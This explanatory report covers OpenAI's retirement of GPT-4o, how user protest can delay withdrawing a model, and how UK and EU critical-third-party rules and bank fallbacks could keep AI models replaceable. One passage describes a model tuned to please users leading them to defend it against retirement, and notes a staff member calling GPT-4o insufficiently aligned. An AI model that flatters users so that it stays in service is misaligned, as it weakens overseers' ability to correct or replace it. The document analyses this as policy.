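OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then users had had six months to adjust, and Altman had announced in October that ChatGPT would offer a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their existing work.

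A company that can't afford to withdraw a model now may be able to later, even if the protesters never publicly change their minds. Suppose the old model costs $10 million a month to run and each subscriber pays $20 a month. If 1 million subscribers would cancel when it was removed, the company would lose $20 million a month to save $10 million, so it keeps the model. If only 200,000 would cancel six months later, the company would lose $4 million a month to save $10 million, so it retires the model.

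The delay may have harmed users. Wu reports that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model", and it stayed in ChatGPT for three more months. This was one employee's opinion, not the company's assessment, and moving emotional conversations to other models may have reduced the harm in the meantime. Software developers lost access to the latest version a few days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, but they could still use the November 2024 version.

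Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o planned its own rescue. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. The model need not foresee this. If developers train models to please users, users will defend the most pleasing ones, which will then tend to last longer.

### Keeping removal affordable

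Financial regulators already have rules for the loss of an important supplier. British banks must identify their most important services and decide how much disruption to each is tolerable. They must then show that they could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible scenario. The rules cover AI like any other technology, but Shelby suspects that many firms have not yet applied them to it.

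Shelby proposes that firms sort their AI systems by what would happen if they lost them. A bank can fairly safely rely on a customer-service assistant if it still has a call center that can take over. A model that checks payments for signs of crime is much riskier if the bank has scrapped the software the model replaced and has no other way to do the checks. In that case, the bank should prepare an exit plan and try to make the model replaceable.

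A fallback that is "documented but not resourced", in Shelby's words, gives no protection. Suppose an assistant answers 8,000 of a bank's 10,000 daily questions, and 40 employees answer the other 2,000. If the assistant disappears, they can answer only 2,000. With 60 more trained employees, the bank could answer 5,000, which might cover all the urgent ones. The extra 60 would cost £2.4 million a year, at £40,000 each.

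The bank will compare that cost with its own losses from an interruption. It has little reason to count the public benefit of a regulator being able to withdraw a faulty model without serious disruption, so it will probably keep too few people. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar underinvestment in their model of cyberattacks. This is an argument for requiring fallbacks instead of leaving them to each bank.

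A second AI provider is cheaper than spare staff, but both providers may fail at the same time if they run on the same cloud. If every bank names the same backup provider, that provider may not have enough computing power for all of them, and a bank cannot tell from its own exit plan which backup the others have named.

Britain and the European Union therefore supervise some suppliers directly. Britain calls them critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* describes the duties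 of designated firms.

The European Union's version is part of its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Regulators began with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* outlines the supervision.

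| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 9 | 19 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
| Main duties | Resilience tests, self-assessments, reports of major incidents | Yearly risk analyses, regular reporting, on-site inspections |

Some of the designated cloud companies also sell AI models, but British oversight covers only particular services, so it does not automatically extend to those models. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* adds that designation is not the same as authorization by the regulators.

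AI developers may join both lists. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* quotes Marc Andries, who directs the European oversight, as saying on December 2, 2026, that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future. He gave no timetable. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. Formal designation can take six months from when the Treasury writes to a company, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.

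The developers are interested in joining the list, whereas some banks objected to being listed as too big to fail. Customers may take designation as a sign of reliability. Lenders could also conclude that governments consider the company hard to replace, and might therefore expect a rescue.

Designation mainly aims to keep a supplier running, and a more reliable supplier gives banks less reason to practice leaving it. A Google Cloud outage in October 2026 affected several European firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted a day. A bank can wait out an outage, but a withdrawn model may never come back. To find out whether it could manage without a model, a bank would have to switch it off and run the service on its fallback for several weeks.
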